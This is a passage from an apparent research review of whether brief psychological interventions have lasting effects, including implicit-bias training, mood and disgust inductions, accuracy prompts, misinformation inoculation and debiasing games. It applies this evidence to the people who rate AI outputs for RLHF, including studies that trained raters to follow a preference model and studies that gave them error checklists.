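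The faking instruction's effect had been much smaller in the 2014 contest, at 0.39. Lai and colleagues suggest that the contest's online volunteers were less willing to follow it than students earning course credit.

Five of the eight real interventions, counting the if-then plan, also included instructions for what to do during the test. Readers of the vivid story were told that the coming task was supposed to affirm that White is bad and Black is good, and that they should keep the story in mind during it. The dodgeball players were told to remember how their teammates had helped them. People who had read about friends and enemies after a nuclear war were told to think about them during the task, and people who had read about multiculturalism were told to think "Black = Good". Participants got no reminder at the second session.

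The fading therefore has at least two possible explanations. The interventions may have changed associations in memory, which then changed back, or they may have given people an instruction to follow for the next ten minutes, which people then stopped following. The design cannot separate the two, although the face-and-word pairing tasks, which included no such instruction, had the smallest pooled effects. Lai and colleagues mention that a reminder just before the second test might have revived the effects, and that to their knowledge nobody had tried this systematically with implicit measures.

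### Did the attitudes spring back?

A student's IAT score before the intervention barely predicted their score days later, which is evidence against the natural interpretation that people have a settled level of bias and returned to it. In Study 2 the two scores correlated at 0.25, so a student who began one standard deviation above average would on average end up only a quarter of a standard deviation above. Across the two studies, correlations between any two of a student's IAT scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.30. When Lai and colleagues asked students directly how warmly they felt toward each group and which they preferred, the answers from the two sessions correlated much more strongly, at 0.84 in Study 1 and 0.86 in Study 2.

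Vuletich and Payne (2019), in *Stability and Change in Implicit Bias*, reanalyzed the scores of 4,842 participants in Study 2 by campus. Individual scores changed mostly at random, but each campus's average returned to its earlier level. Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021), in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, report a correlation of 0.72 between a campus's first and later averages. The high correlation disappeared when students were randomly assigned to imaginary campuses, so the real campuses did differ. Vuletich and Payne concluded that the bias is in the environment and that the individual's share of it is temporary. Payne and colleagues give the example of students who pass a Confederate monument on the way to class. The monument might bring the same associations to mind every day, whatever the students had read in a laboratory the day before.

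The psychologists Connor and Evers objected in 2020 that ordinary measurement error explains the same pattern. If each person has a stable level of bias but the test measures it badly, individual scores will vary from one test to the next, while the errors cancel out in a campus average. They gave a deliberately absurd example to show that a stable average doesn't make bias mainly a property of the setting. Average IAT scores on a public website differ slightly by day of the week, peaking on Sundays, and these averages correlate at 0.95 on retest, yet nobody would conclude that implicit bias is mainly a property of the day of the week. Payne and colleagues replied that the objection restates their own model, in which both people and settings contribute, and that a reliable Sunday effect across a whole country could matter.

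Good evidence supports the measurement-error account. Replication Index's *defund implicit bias research* (2020), a blog post critical of the field, cites a correlation of about 0.4 between IATs taken within a few hours of each other, and only about 0.2 between two similar race IATs in the same session. Attitudes hardly have time to change within a session, so much of the instability over several days must be noise too. The 2016 studies also used a shortened version of the test, which probably made it noisier. Replication Index's *Racial Bias as a Trait* (2019) makes a related argument. Even when scores agree better within a session than across sessions, the session may have distorted the measurement without changing the person's bias, and repeated testing cannot show which of the two changed.

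Shuffling shows that campuses differ, but the differences could come from a campus's surroundings or from who enrolls there. Vuletich and Payne found that markers of structural inequality predicted campus averages, which favors the surroundings as the explanation. However, students were not randomly assigned to campuses, so who enrolls could still explain the differences.

So the data do not show that individual students returned to their old attitudes, or that their attitudes really fluctuated. But the effect is a difference between randomly assigned groups, and that difference had nearly vanished by the second test, whichever way individual attitudes moved.

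### What happens outside the test

The 2016 studies belong to a large literature in which effects are rarely measured beyond the first session. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Of the 571 separate samples, only 38 completed an implicit measure after a delay longer than one session, and only 17 received an intervention spread over several sessions. An earlier version of the analysis, which Lai and colleagues cite, found that 22 of 585 studies had tested for lasting change. Nine found it, seven did not, and six had mixed results. These results are more varied than the 2016 studies alone would suggest, but they come from few studies, and failures in this field may go unpublished.

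The immediate effects were modest. Procedures that paired a group with opposite associations, or gave people a goal of showing less bias, shifted implicit measures by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. Inducing a positive or negative mood had no detectable effect. Even the modest effects may be overestimated, because nonsignificant results appeared only about 37 percent as often as chance variation would predict.

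Forscher and colleagues also found that the procedures had smaller effects on the attitudes people reported than on implicit measures, and mostly trivial effects on behavior, such as how close someone sat to a Black person. The exception was procedures that threatened people's sense of themselves, which changed behavior by 0.39 of a standard deviation but barely changed implicit measures. In a mediation analysis of the 63 samples with usable data, the team found no evidence that procedures changed behavior by changing implicit measures.

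That last result is weaker than it sounds. A shift of 0.23 in the implicit measure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.11 between receiving a procedure and scoring lower, and implicit measures in these studies correlated with behavior at only 0.09. Any effect on behavior through the implicit measure would be roughly the product of these correlations, or 0.01. The 63 samples could hardly distinguish that from zero, though an effect that small would also have little practical use.

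Forscher and colleagues also compared procedures that taught people something new with those that only reminded them of familiar ideas, a comparison relevant to choosing between teaching people and warning them. The two kinds did equally well in 16 of 19 statistical models, and the three exceptions followed no clear pattern. Because nearly all the studies measured outcomes immediately, the comparison doesn't show whether what people learn lasts longer than what they are reminded of.

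### Training people to break a habit

The main evidence for a lasting effect comes from a longer intervention, the prejudice habit-breaking training. It treats unintended bias as a habit that people can break if they are motivated, notice it and keep practicing. In about an hour, participants learn strategies such as replacing stereotyped thoughts when they notice them, imagining people who contradict the stereotype, and looking for details about the individual. Devine, Forscher and colleagues (2012) reported in *Long-term reduction in implicit race bias* that the training lowered IAT scores for up to eight weeks. It also increased people's awareness of bias and their concern about discrimination.

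The effect on the IAT did not replicate. In *Breaking the prejudice habit* (2017), Forscher, Mitamura and colleagues repeated the experiment with 292 people, more than three times as many as in the original, and measured every outcome every other day for two weeks. IAT scores fell in both the trained and control groups, which practice with the test could explain. *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care*, a 2022 review, also notes that nobody had reproduced the eight-week result.

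The results for awareness and concern were better. Cox (2022), in *Developing scientifically validated bias and diversity trainings that work*, reports that these effects appeared again in two trials larger than the first, which had 91 students. Cox helped develop the training and is not a neutral judge of it. In the 2017 replication, the effect on awareness was already declining in the second week. Two years later, though, when the team recruited a subsample again, trained participants were more likely than controls to object on a public online forum to an essay that endorsed racial stereotyping. Forscher and colleagues argue that lasting changes in what people know and believe matter more for behavior than changes in implicit bias. The forum result is encouraging, but it covers one behavior in part of one sample, and the people who agreed to return may have been those who cared most about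 the subject.

Awareness of bias does not reliably change what people do. *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail* (Schmader, Dennehy and Baron, 2022) describes an experiment at a large professional services firm in which employees watched an hour-long video about gender bias, bias in general or communication. Those who learned about bias expressed more support for women and stronger intentions to be inclusive. But when they later had the chance to mentor new employees or nominate a colleague for recognition, they did no more for women than the control group did. Schmader and colleagues recommend treating biased associations and the regulation of behavior as separate targets, since someone can keep an association and still stop it from affecting a decision.

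Most newer studies still don't measure long-term effects. *Tackling healthcare providers bias* (Grammoustianou, Maccarone and colleagues, 2025) reviewed interventions for doctors, nurses and other health workers, mostly single sessions. About three quarters of the studies it assessed for efficacy reported positive results. But of 110 studies, only 30 looked at long-term effects, 38 measured what health workers did, and two added a booster session. Nearly three quarters were not randomized, so many of the reported gains could come from practice or from participants knowing what the trainers hoped to see.

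Longer exposure may have more lasting effects. Lai and colleagues cite a program in which sixth-graders studied the music and culture of Cape Verde for six months and showed less bias against dark-skinned people up to two years afterward. They also list promising studies of semester-long courses and of roommates of different races, but most of these measured people during the experience, not after it. The six-month program for children is also weak evidence of how a warning screen would affect adult contractors.

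### What carries over to rating AI outputs

The participants in these studies did not rate AI outputs. Unlike someone taking the IAT, a rater comparing two chatbot answers has time to think and usually knows what the developer wants, which should affect how long an intervention's effect lasts. The measure in the bias studies most similar to a rating is the direct question about racial preferences. Answers to it were steady over several days, and the nine interventions did not change them even at first. If AI ratings behaved the same way, a short intervention would have little effect on them from the start.

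Ratings of chatbot answers probably do not behave quite the same way as stated racial preferences. Most adults have had years to settle on what they will say about racial groups, whereas participants who rejudged pairs of chatbot answers after three days repeated only 68 percent of their choices. A warning may therefore change ratings more than it changes stated racial preferences. We cannot infer how long that change would last from the timing of the IAT results, because those results depend on a noisy measure of speed that people can shift by following an instruction.

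The lesson of the sham does apply to AI raters, because it is about how to interpret a result, not how long a particular attitude lasts. Raters who give long answers lower scores just after a warning may only be following the warning. Following it is enough if the warning appears at every session, but not if the developer treats the new ratings as evidence of what people really prefer.

It is safest to assume that most of the immediate effect of one-time preparation will be gone within days unless a delayed test shows otherwise. The size of any effect on raters is hard to predict because they differ from the people studied. In the meta-analysis, procedures that gave people a goal of showing less bias had larger effects in non-student samples than in student samples (0.44 against 0.24), while procedures that worked indirectly on associations had smaller ones (0.08 against 0.28). A warning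 to raters is more like the first kind of procedure, so it might work better on contractors than on students, at least at first.

Effects may also last longer when people are forming a new opinion. The meta-analysis and the 2016 studies covered only associations that people already had. Forscher and colleagues contrast these with an experiment in which several hundred people read about unfamiliar policy proposals randomly attributed to Democrats or Republicans. The attribution shaped people's attitudes toward the proposals, and the link between their implicit and explicit attitudes was still present five days later. A rater who learns on the first day what counts as an invented citation, having never thought about it before, may be more like those readers than like a student whose associations about race go back to childhood.

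## Which other short interventions last

The effects of a short intervention may last when people come away with something such as a new fact or a practiced skill, and fade when the intervention only brings a feeling or a familiar idea to mind. This hypothesis comes from the people who formed an opinion about an unfamiliar policy and still held it five days later. Experiments on moods, reminders, persuasion and training allow a rough test of it. Participants in those experiments judged their own lives, moral dilemmas or news headlines, so applying the results to people who rate AI outputs is an inference.

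### Moods and disgust

The usual explanation of how moods affect judgments goes back to *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, a 1983 paper by the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore. Schwarz and Clore (2003) recalled its two experiments in *Mood as Information*. In the first, 61 undergraduates sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room, described a happy or sad event from their lives in detail, and then rated their satisfaction with life. Describing a sad event lowered the ratings, but had little effect on students who had heard beforehand that the room made people tense and depressed. In the second, interviewers telephoned 84 students on sunny or rainy days. Students reported being more satisfied with their lives on sunny days, unless the interviewer first asked about the weather.

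Schwarz and Clore concluded that people judge something partly by how they feel about it, and can mistake a mood from elsewhere for a reaction to the thing itself. Once they notice where the mood came from, they discount it. The same applies to ideas that an earlier task has brought to mind. On this account, a mood induction such as a cheerful film clip can fail either because the mood fades or because the rater realizes the clip was meant to produce it.

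The weather result has not held up well. Data Colada, a blog that re-examines published findings in behavioral science, compares it with a later study by Feddersen and colleagues that surveyed the same people repeatedly. Small effects should have been easier to find in the later study, because answers varied slightly less and the repeated surveys let the researchers remove stable differences between people, which made up half of the variance. Data Colada judges the existing data "overwhelmingly inconsistent" with an effect of current weather on reported life satisfaction, but adds that the theory about moods could still be right.

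Evidence that moods change moral judgments is also thin. In *Manipulations of Emotional Context Shape Moral Judgment* (2006), Valdesolo and DeSteno showed 79 people five minutes of either a television comedy or a documentary about a Spanish village, then asked whether it is appropriate to push a large man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Ten of the 41 who watched the comedy said yes, compared with three of the 38 who watched the documentary. The comedy made no difference to answers to a version of the dilemma in which nobody has to push anyone. The footbridge result is barely significant (p = 0.048). If one of the ten had said no, the p-value would have been 0.08.

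Valdesolo and DeSteno based their main analysis on a single pair of dilemmas because they expected more stories about moral violations to quickly spoil participants' good mood. By the same reasoning, a rater who watches a comedy clip and then scores replies to people in crisis would lose the good mood within minutes.

Disgust is the emotion that moral psychologists have studied most in this way. In 2011 Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz gave 57 people a bitter drink, a sweet drink or water, and asked how wrong it was to do such things as take bribes or eat one's own dead dog. The bitter drink made judgments much harsher than water did (d = 1.09). Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 11 studies with 1,137 people (*Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*). The pooled effects were smaller than the original ones, and all their confidence intervals included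 zero. In one analysis the bitter drink produced harsher judgments than water, but not harsher than the sweet drink. Ghelfi and colleagues also cite a 2015 meta-analysis by Landy and Goodwin, which combined many ways of inducing disgust and found an average effect of 0.11, or −0.01 after a correction for missing unpublished studies.

The philosopher Joshua Knobe (2024) generalizes from failures like these in *Brief Changes to the Situation Don’t Have Much Impact on Judgments*, arguing that people's judgments stay stable when someone briefly alters their emotions or makes them reason more. If emotions do shape judgments, he argues, they probably do so over years. He is writing mainly about philosophical questions, and a choice between two nearly equal chatbot answers may be easier to influence than a view about killing one person to save five. Even so, a developer who plans to put raters in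 a good mood should first check that the mood changes their ratings at all.

### Reminders about accuracy

An accuracy prompt is a short message or question that gets people to think about whether news is true before they decide what to share. It doesn't teach them anything new, since nearly everyone already knows that accuracy matters. This makes it the intervention most similar to a warning screen for raters. Its immediate effect is well established. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, pooled all 20 of their group's relevant experiments, with 26,863 participants. The prompts reduced intentions to share false headlines by 10 percent relative to the control groups.

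Nobody has properly measured how this effect declines. Pennycook and Rand found no significant weakening from one headline to the next, but each experiment lasted only one sitting. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* (2024) found no clear weakening either, though it probably had too few participants to detect one. But in two of its three conditions, the gap in sharing false headlines between prompted and unprompted people seemed to narrow as the session went on.

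In an experiment outside the laboratory, researchers sent Twitter users an accuracy message and recorded what they posted over the next 24 hours. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* reports that the experiment lacked the statistical power to test for longer effects, and that the researchers could not see when anyone had read the message. The article also predicts that the effect is brief because attention is fickle, which is a reasonable guess and agrees with the hypothesis. For a developer, the useful finding is that one reminder probably lasts through a short rating session.

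### Conversations that change beliefs

Some conversations have changed people's views for months. In deep canvassing, a canvasser knocks on a voter's door, asks for their opinion without judging it, and encourages them to recall a relevant experience, such as being treated as different. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, tested conversations of about ten minutes with 501 voters in Miami. A control group talked about recycling. Voters who had the conversation about transgender people showed less prejudice three months later. They also gave more support to a law against discrimination, even after seeing arguments against it.

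The result held up in later work, but the effect was much smaller. In 2020 Kalla and Broockman reported three more experiments, in which 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters about transgender people or unauthorized immigrants. In the first, conversations that included an exchange of personal stories reduced hostile attitudes toward immigrants by about 0.08 of a standard deviation, and the reduction lasted at least four months. Conversations in the same experiment that relied on arguments alone had no effect. Exchanging stories may give people something new to remember, though hardly new information in the ordinary sense.

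AI dialogues about conspiracy theories fit the hypothesis better. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it, then discussed it over three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had told to change the person's mind. Control participants chatted with the model about something unrelated. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later. In follow-up work, the team told the model to persuade people without using facts or evidence, and the effect disappeared. The facts and evidence therefore seem to have caused the change, though the follow-up measured only the immediate effect.

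How long an intervention lasts also depends on what people hear afterwards. *One Dose Is Not Enough* tested World Health Organization infographics that corrected myths about COVID-19. The infographics made people less inclined to believe or share false statements, but this benefit shrank only for statements that people soon encountered again as misinformation. A fact about how to rate could presumably lose its effect in the same way if the next batch of instructions or a colleague in the chat room contradicted it.

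### One session of practice

Training in judgment has some of the most encouraging results. Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, had people play a computer game or watch a video about common errors of reasoning, such as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The games reduced the measured biases by at least 32 percent immediately and by at least 24 percent when people were tested again two or more months later. For the videos, both figures were about 19 percent. The games included practice and personal feedback, which may explain why they worked better.

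These tests resembled the training, and people who recognize a test of bias may be on guard. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, avoided this problem. They trained 290 graduate students, who also solved a business case modeled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Nobody told the students that the case was related to the training. Because of course schedules, some solved it before the training and others after. Those who had already been trained were 29 percent less likely to choose the inferior solution, which confirmed the initial hypothesis. The schedules did not assign students at random, so the two groups could have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that the training transferred to a new task.

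A smaller study shows how practice can look more effective than it is. In *Performance-related feedback as a strategy to overcome spontaneous occupational stereotypes* (Finnegan, Garnham and Oakhill, 2023), students saw two words, such as "surgeon" and "mother", and judged whether both could describe the same person. They made more mistakes when the pair went against a stereotype. In the second experiment, 36 students received feedback after each of 152 answers. Their accuracy on pairs that went against a stereotype then rose by 6.5 percentage points, even with new job titles, and was still high a week later.

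That experiment had no control group. When Finnegan and colleagues compared these students with 30 untrained ones from their first experiment, the trained students' advantage in accuracy on new job titles was only marginal, and they were no faster. They also improved on a part of the task that did not involve overcoming stereotypes. Their accuracy in rejecting pairs of a female family term and a word that is male by definition, though often used for both sexes, rose from 73 to 92 percent. They were evidently learning the task's rules along with anything they learned about stereotypes, so their better scores need not mean less bias, as with the sham in the implicit-bias studies.

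### How fast inoculation fades

The best evidence on how quickly the effects fade comes from inoculation against misinformation. An inoculation warns people that someone may try to mislead them, then shows them a weakened example and explains the trick. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 participants. The experiments compared a text about the scientific consensus on climate change, a game called Bad News in which players spread invented misinformation, and a short video about emotionally manipulative language. Some participants received a booster after eight or nine days. The effects below are values of d relative to the control group, and positive values mean better resistance.

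| Intervention | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days, no booster | After 29 days, with booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 (same text again) |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | not significant | not significant (new version of the game) |
| Video | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 (same video), 0.26 (threat reminder), 0.44 (memory booster) |

The text lost about half of its effect in the first eight days and much less in the following three weeks. If the effect had kept shrinking by about 8 percent a day, as it did at first, it would have fallen to 0.07 by day 29. This pattern is typical of forgetting, so a test after one week predicts the effect over the following month better than a test after one hour does.

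Part of the lasting effect probably came from people learning from the inoculation how strongly scientists agree that humans cause global warming. People who read only a misleading petition lowered their estimate of the share of scientists who agree, from 84 to 80 percent. Those who read the inoculation first raised theirs from 85 to 92 percent, whereas protection from the petition alone would only have prevented a drop.

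The video's durability is less certain. Maertens and colleagues report a significant effect at 29 days in their last and largest video experiment, but they say in their discussion that video effects lose significance within two weeks. They also think that quizzing people after an intervention strengthens their memory of it. If so, measuring an effect early may help preserve it, and raters who never take a quiz would forget sooner.

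Across the three formats, people who remembered more of the intervention resisted misinformation better, and memory predicted resistance more strongly than motivation did. Maertens and colleagues conclude that inoculation fades mainly because people forget it. The booster results partly support this conclusion. A video that only reminded people of the threat hardly helped, while one that went over the technique again restored the effect to at least its original size.

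Other results fit the memory account less well. Showing the original video a second time raised memory scores slightly more than the memory booster did (0.33 versus 0.27 standard deviations), but barely improved people's ability to spot manipulation. The second game also improved memory without restoring a significant effect. People can apparently remember what an intervention contained without using it. Attentive people also probably both remember more and judge better, so the link between memory and judgment does not prove that one causes the other.

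### Repeating an intervention before every session

If an effect fades within days, the obvious remedy is to repeat the intervention before each session. A single repetition seems to do no harm. In the text experiment, the effect three weeks after the second reading was 0.48 for people who read the message twice and 0.28 for those who had read it once, though the difference could be due to chance. In *One Dose Is Not Enough*, a second round of infographics maintained the benefit of the first without increasing it.

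Neither study repeated anything more than once. A rater who works five days a week on a six-week contract would see a daily screen 30 times, and could easily be clicking past it by the tenth. The effect of repetition probably depends on the kind of intervention. Repeating facts should slow forgetting until there is nothing left to learn. A mood induction should lose its effect fastest, because raters who see a comedy clip every morning will soon guess its purpose and, by Schwarz and Clore's account, will then discount the mood. A reminder falls somewhere in between, because it has to catch the rater's attention each time and familiar messages are bad at that.

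A developer could test fairly cheaply whether a repeated warning loses its effect by randomly assigning raters to see it at every session, every fifth session, or only the first. If the raters who see it every time do better at first but then fall back toward the others, the effect is fading. A few sessions without any warning would show whether the repetition had taught them anything that lasts without it.

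### How well the hypothesis holds

The interventions that lasted give the hypothesis its best support. The AI dialogues, the inoculation text and the debiasing games all gave people something to keep, and their effects were still measurable after a month or more. The other half of the hypothesis, that the effects of salience alone fade, is plausible but has little direct support. Researchers tracked the effects of accuracy prompts for at most a day, and the experiments on mood and disgust measured judgments only within the session, where the effect was often doubtful. The main evidence of fading after a substantial delay comes from the work on implicit bias, which mixed reminders and instructions with other material.

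Two cases contradict the simple version. The effects of deep canvassing lasted for months even though arguments alone did nothing, so an intervention can last without new facts. Bad News gave its players active practice, but its effect faded sooner than that of a short text, so practice is not enough. One possible reason is that its players practiced producing misinformation but were tested on recognizing it. The debiasing games, by contrast, gave people practice and feedback on their own judgments. Bad News also covered six techniques, while the text covered a single claim, which must be easier to remember.

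The interventions with lasting effects also tended to take more effort. Talking to a stranger at the door or defending a conspiracy theory against a well-informed opponent is harder than reading a prompt, and that effort might explain the results as well as new information does. Length alone probably doesn't explain them, because Maertens and colleagues found that a short video could work as well as a longer one. No experiment described here can separate effort from information, because none kept effort the same while varying whether people learned something new.

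A warning that people overvalue long answers is new information to a rater who has never heard this, but only a reminder to an experienced rater. If the hypothesis is right, the warning's effect should last longer in the first rater. A developer could check this by asking raters what they know about length bias before showing them the warning, then comparing how long the effect lasts.

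## What has been tried on people who rate AI

Researchers have begun to test interventions on people who rate AI systems or whose choices are used to train them. These people are easy to influence within a session, but there is much less evidence about whether the effects last, because most of the experiments ran for only one session.

### Instructions and manipulations

Instructions define what raters judge. For example, a developer may ask raters which of two answers contains fewer factual errors, and they can comply without changing their minds about anything. A manipulation, such as a mood induction, changes the raters rather than the task.

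Persistence matters less for an instruction than for a film clip meant to set a mood, because a developer can print the instruction beside every item but can't play the clip before each one. If the ratings change after the developer removes the instruction, that doesn't show they were unstable, since the raters are now answering a different question.

The drawback of an instruction is that the labels reflect its writer's standard. If raters follow "choose the shorter answer when in doubt", we learn little from their choices about which length they prefer. Many interventions also have features of both types. Raters who are warned about length bias are being told to disregard length, but the warning may also leave them suspicious of long answers for the rest of the day.

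### Two rules for judging a drive

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get raters to choose the way a training algorithm assumes they do, without changing what the raters wanted. Such an algorithm has to assume a preference model, a rule for how raters turn their goals into choices. When the rule fits badly, researchers usually look for a better one rather than try to change raters' choices.

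The raters compared short drives by a van on a grid. In the paper's main example, each move subtracts one point, a coin adds one and reaching the goal adds 50. One drive collects more points along the way and the other makes better progress toward the goal, so which is better depends on the rule used to compare them.

Partial return is the sum of the points earned during the drive. Regret is the number of points the driver's decisions gave up. If V is the most a perfect driver could still earn from a given position, and every move has a predictable result, then

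regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)].

Suppose the van starts five moves from the goal, so a perfect driver would finish with 50 − 5 = 45 points. On path A, the van detours to collect a coin and is six moves from the goal after three moves. Its partial return is −3 + 1 = −2. It can still finish with at most −2 + 50 − 6 = 42 points, so its regret is 3. On path B, the van drives straight toward the goal for three moves and has two left. Its partial return is −3, but it can still finish with 45 points, so its regret is 0.

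Partial return favors path A by one point, and regret favors path B by three. Given these differences, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 73 percent of raters would choose A if they judged by partial return, and 95 percent would choose B if they judged by regret. If most raters chose B, an algorithm that assumed partial return might wrongly infer that they disliked coins.

### Showing, training and rewording

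All the raters learned the scoring before rating, so the researchers could count how often the raters' choices matched each rule. They tested three interventions, each with a partial return group, a regret group and a control group.

In the first experiment, 124 people rated drives, and the two influenced groups saw each drive's partial return or regret on the screen. Nobody told them to use the number. A real developer couldn't show raters these numbers, because calculating either one requires knowing the raters' goals, which is what the developer is trying to learn. The experiment only tested whether raters could be influenced at all.

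The second experiment trained people to work out the quantity themselves. They calculated it for several drives, studied an example of using it to choose, and practiced on sets of six pairs, with feedback on their choices. They also learned what to ignore, such as a van's chance of scoring more later. They then rated 50 pairs without numbers on the screen. The session took about half an hour, roughly twice as long as without the training. Each group had ten people.

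The third experiment had nine people per group and changed only the question they answered. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the regret group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table gives the percentage of choices that matched each rule, including those from a follow-up in which trained raters moved to a new game.

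| Intervention | Partial return: control | Partial return: influenced | Regret: control | Regret: influenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 48.6 | 75.3 | 55.9 | 75.8 |
| Training, same game | 53.7 | 75.5 | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| Training, new game | 60.0 | 86.3 | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| Changing the question | 54.8 | 65.2 | 69.9 | 68.7 |

Showing people the quantity worked for both rules, partial return and regret, and so did training them in the same game. Rewording the question worked only for partial return. People already leaned toward regret, which left less room to push them further.

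The training result is partly an effect of instructions. For each of the 50 pairs, trained raters answered a question that restated their rule, such as "which path has the highest score so far?" The experiment therefore can't show how much the training contributed on its own, or whether its effect would last if raters went back to being asked "Which path do you prefer?"

The raters also followed a rule they did not fully accept. The researchers asked those who had learned partial return how often they agreed that the better path was the one with the higher score so far. Their average answer was 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), compared with 6.3 for the regret rule. As with the students who faked the Implicit Association Test, the raters' new answers are not evidence of new views, but here the researchers aimed to change only the answers.

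These results come from very few people. The significance tests for training treated several hundred choices as independent, although only ten people per group had made them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also replaced raters who misunderstood the game or failed an attention check. They removed nine of 19 people from each of the control and partial-return groups but only one of 11 from the regret group, so the people who remained may have differed in more than their training.

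Training people to follow regret helped the algorithm learn a scoring rule that led to near-optimal driving more often, but training them to follow partial return made the learned rule worse than the control group's, even though their choices fit the algorithm's assumption better. The researchers attribute this to a known difficulty in recovering scores from partial returns.

A reworded question can also have the wrong effect. In another version of the game, the van could enter a tunnel and come out of a random one, so a good decision could end badly. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make ten raters consider where the van ended up, luck included. It had no significant effect in that direction, but it significantly moved their choices toward regret, a measure of the decision itself that excludes luck.

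### When trained raters moved to a new game

Developers often can't train raters on the exact material they will judge later. To test whether training transfers to new material, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave new raters the same training with the van, then taught them a new game in which a spaceship tries to reach Earth through asteroid fields and space junk. The points were also different. For example, each move subtracted 5 points and a gold nugget added 3. The raters judged 50 pairs of flights immediately after learning the new game, so this experiment did not test whether the effects of training last.

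The partial-return training transferred, and about 86 percent of the trained raters' choices matched the rule, compared with 60 percent in the control group. The effect of the regret training disappeared, and about 73 percent of choices matched the rule in both groups.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, since learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game may have been too much for one sitting. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), raters who had learned regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 on average, compared with 1.2 for those who had learned partial return. The regret group also rated themselves worse at determining the quantity they had learned, averaging 4.6 out of 7 compared with 6.0. Neither difference was significant in the original experiment, where both kinds of training had worked.

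The evidence for fatigue is suggestive at best. An average of 2.4 is still near the easy end of the scale, and regret may be hard to calculate in an unfamiliar game even for raters who aren't tired, because it requires finding the best route, while partial return requires only addition. Between the two games, the trained raters' match with regret fell only from 75.4 to 72.6 percent, while the control group's rose from 68.8 to 72.9 percent. The comparison is rough because the games and the people were different, but it suggests that the effect vanished partly because untrained raters already followed regret more closely in the new game.

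The regret-trained raters' choices did not shift measurably, but the scoring rule learned from them still led to near-optimal flying more often than the one learned from the control group. With ten people per group, this difference could easily be luck.

If difficulty is the explanation, simple rules should transfer better than complicated ones. A rater who has practiced counting false statements in chatbot answers can probably do the same with medical summaries. Someone trained to judge whether an answer sets up the rest of a conversation well would have to work out what that means for a summary. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of calculation, but they have not yet tested this.

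The method applies mainly to raters who judge a series of decisions. In most language model training, raters judge a single response, and the differences between these rules largely disappear. The interventions may be more useful for AI agents that work through long tasks, where raters have to decide whether to reward a good result or good decisions along the way.

### Checklists and bias warnings

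A checklist is closer to what chatbot raters see every day. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) had one group of crowdworkers check AI-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for errors such as repetition, false statements and needless refusals, then rate each text's overall quality from 1 to 5. Another group gave only the overall score, using whatever criteria they thought important.

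For almost every type of error, the overall scores matched the error marks more closely in the group that had used the checklist. Hosking and colleagues conclude that the checklist primed the raters to give more weight to the errors they had just looked for.

That is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates the effect. Suppose a rater wrongly believes that an answer contradicts itself. With the checklist, the same person marks the error and lowers the overall score, so the mark and the score agree. Without the checklist, the score comes from someone else, who may not have made that mistake. The correlation would therefore be higher in the checklist group even if the checklist had changed nobody's score. A cleaner test would compare both groups' scores with error marks from a third group.

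The checklist had little effect on average scores. In the first round of the study, which covered four AI models and a set of reference texts, the two groups' averages for each source differed by at most 0.13 points, though that was enough to change which source came first.

The study can't show whether the effect lasts. Workers could return for up to 200 tasks, but the researchers barred them from doing more than one type of rating, so nobody who had used the checklist later scored answers without it. If the effect depends on seeing the checklist, a developer can keep it on the screen.

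However, raters can't always follow an instruction, even one they have just read. Repeating it can keep them from forgetting it, but doesn't give them the time or skill to carry it out. Hosking and colleagues told the checklist group to judge each type of error separately, and to judge factual accuracy regardless of what the user had asked. When they included some answers to a different request, raters correctly marked these as irrelevant but also found more factual errors in them, apparently because a bad overall impression influenced their other judgments. The instructions also asked raters to look facts up. In a later round, raters marked factual errors in at most 5 percent of ordinary answers, whereas the researchers found them in at least 15 percent of the sample they checked.

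Warnings about bias also mix instruction with reminder. In *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju (2019) asked crowdworkers to judge whether statements on controversial topics were biased. Workers with strong opinions on a topic gave more slanted labels, and experienced workers also failed to set their opinions aside. The remedies included reminding workers that their views could affect their labels, and the researchers report that such slant can be reduced. This is the nearest precedent for a warning screen. The labels came from the same task in which the remedy appeared, so the study supports showing a warning at every session but not relying on one shown a month earlier.

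### Telling people that their choices will train an AI

The best evidence of an effect that lasted into another session comes from the ultimatum game, an economic game in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers they consider unfair.

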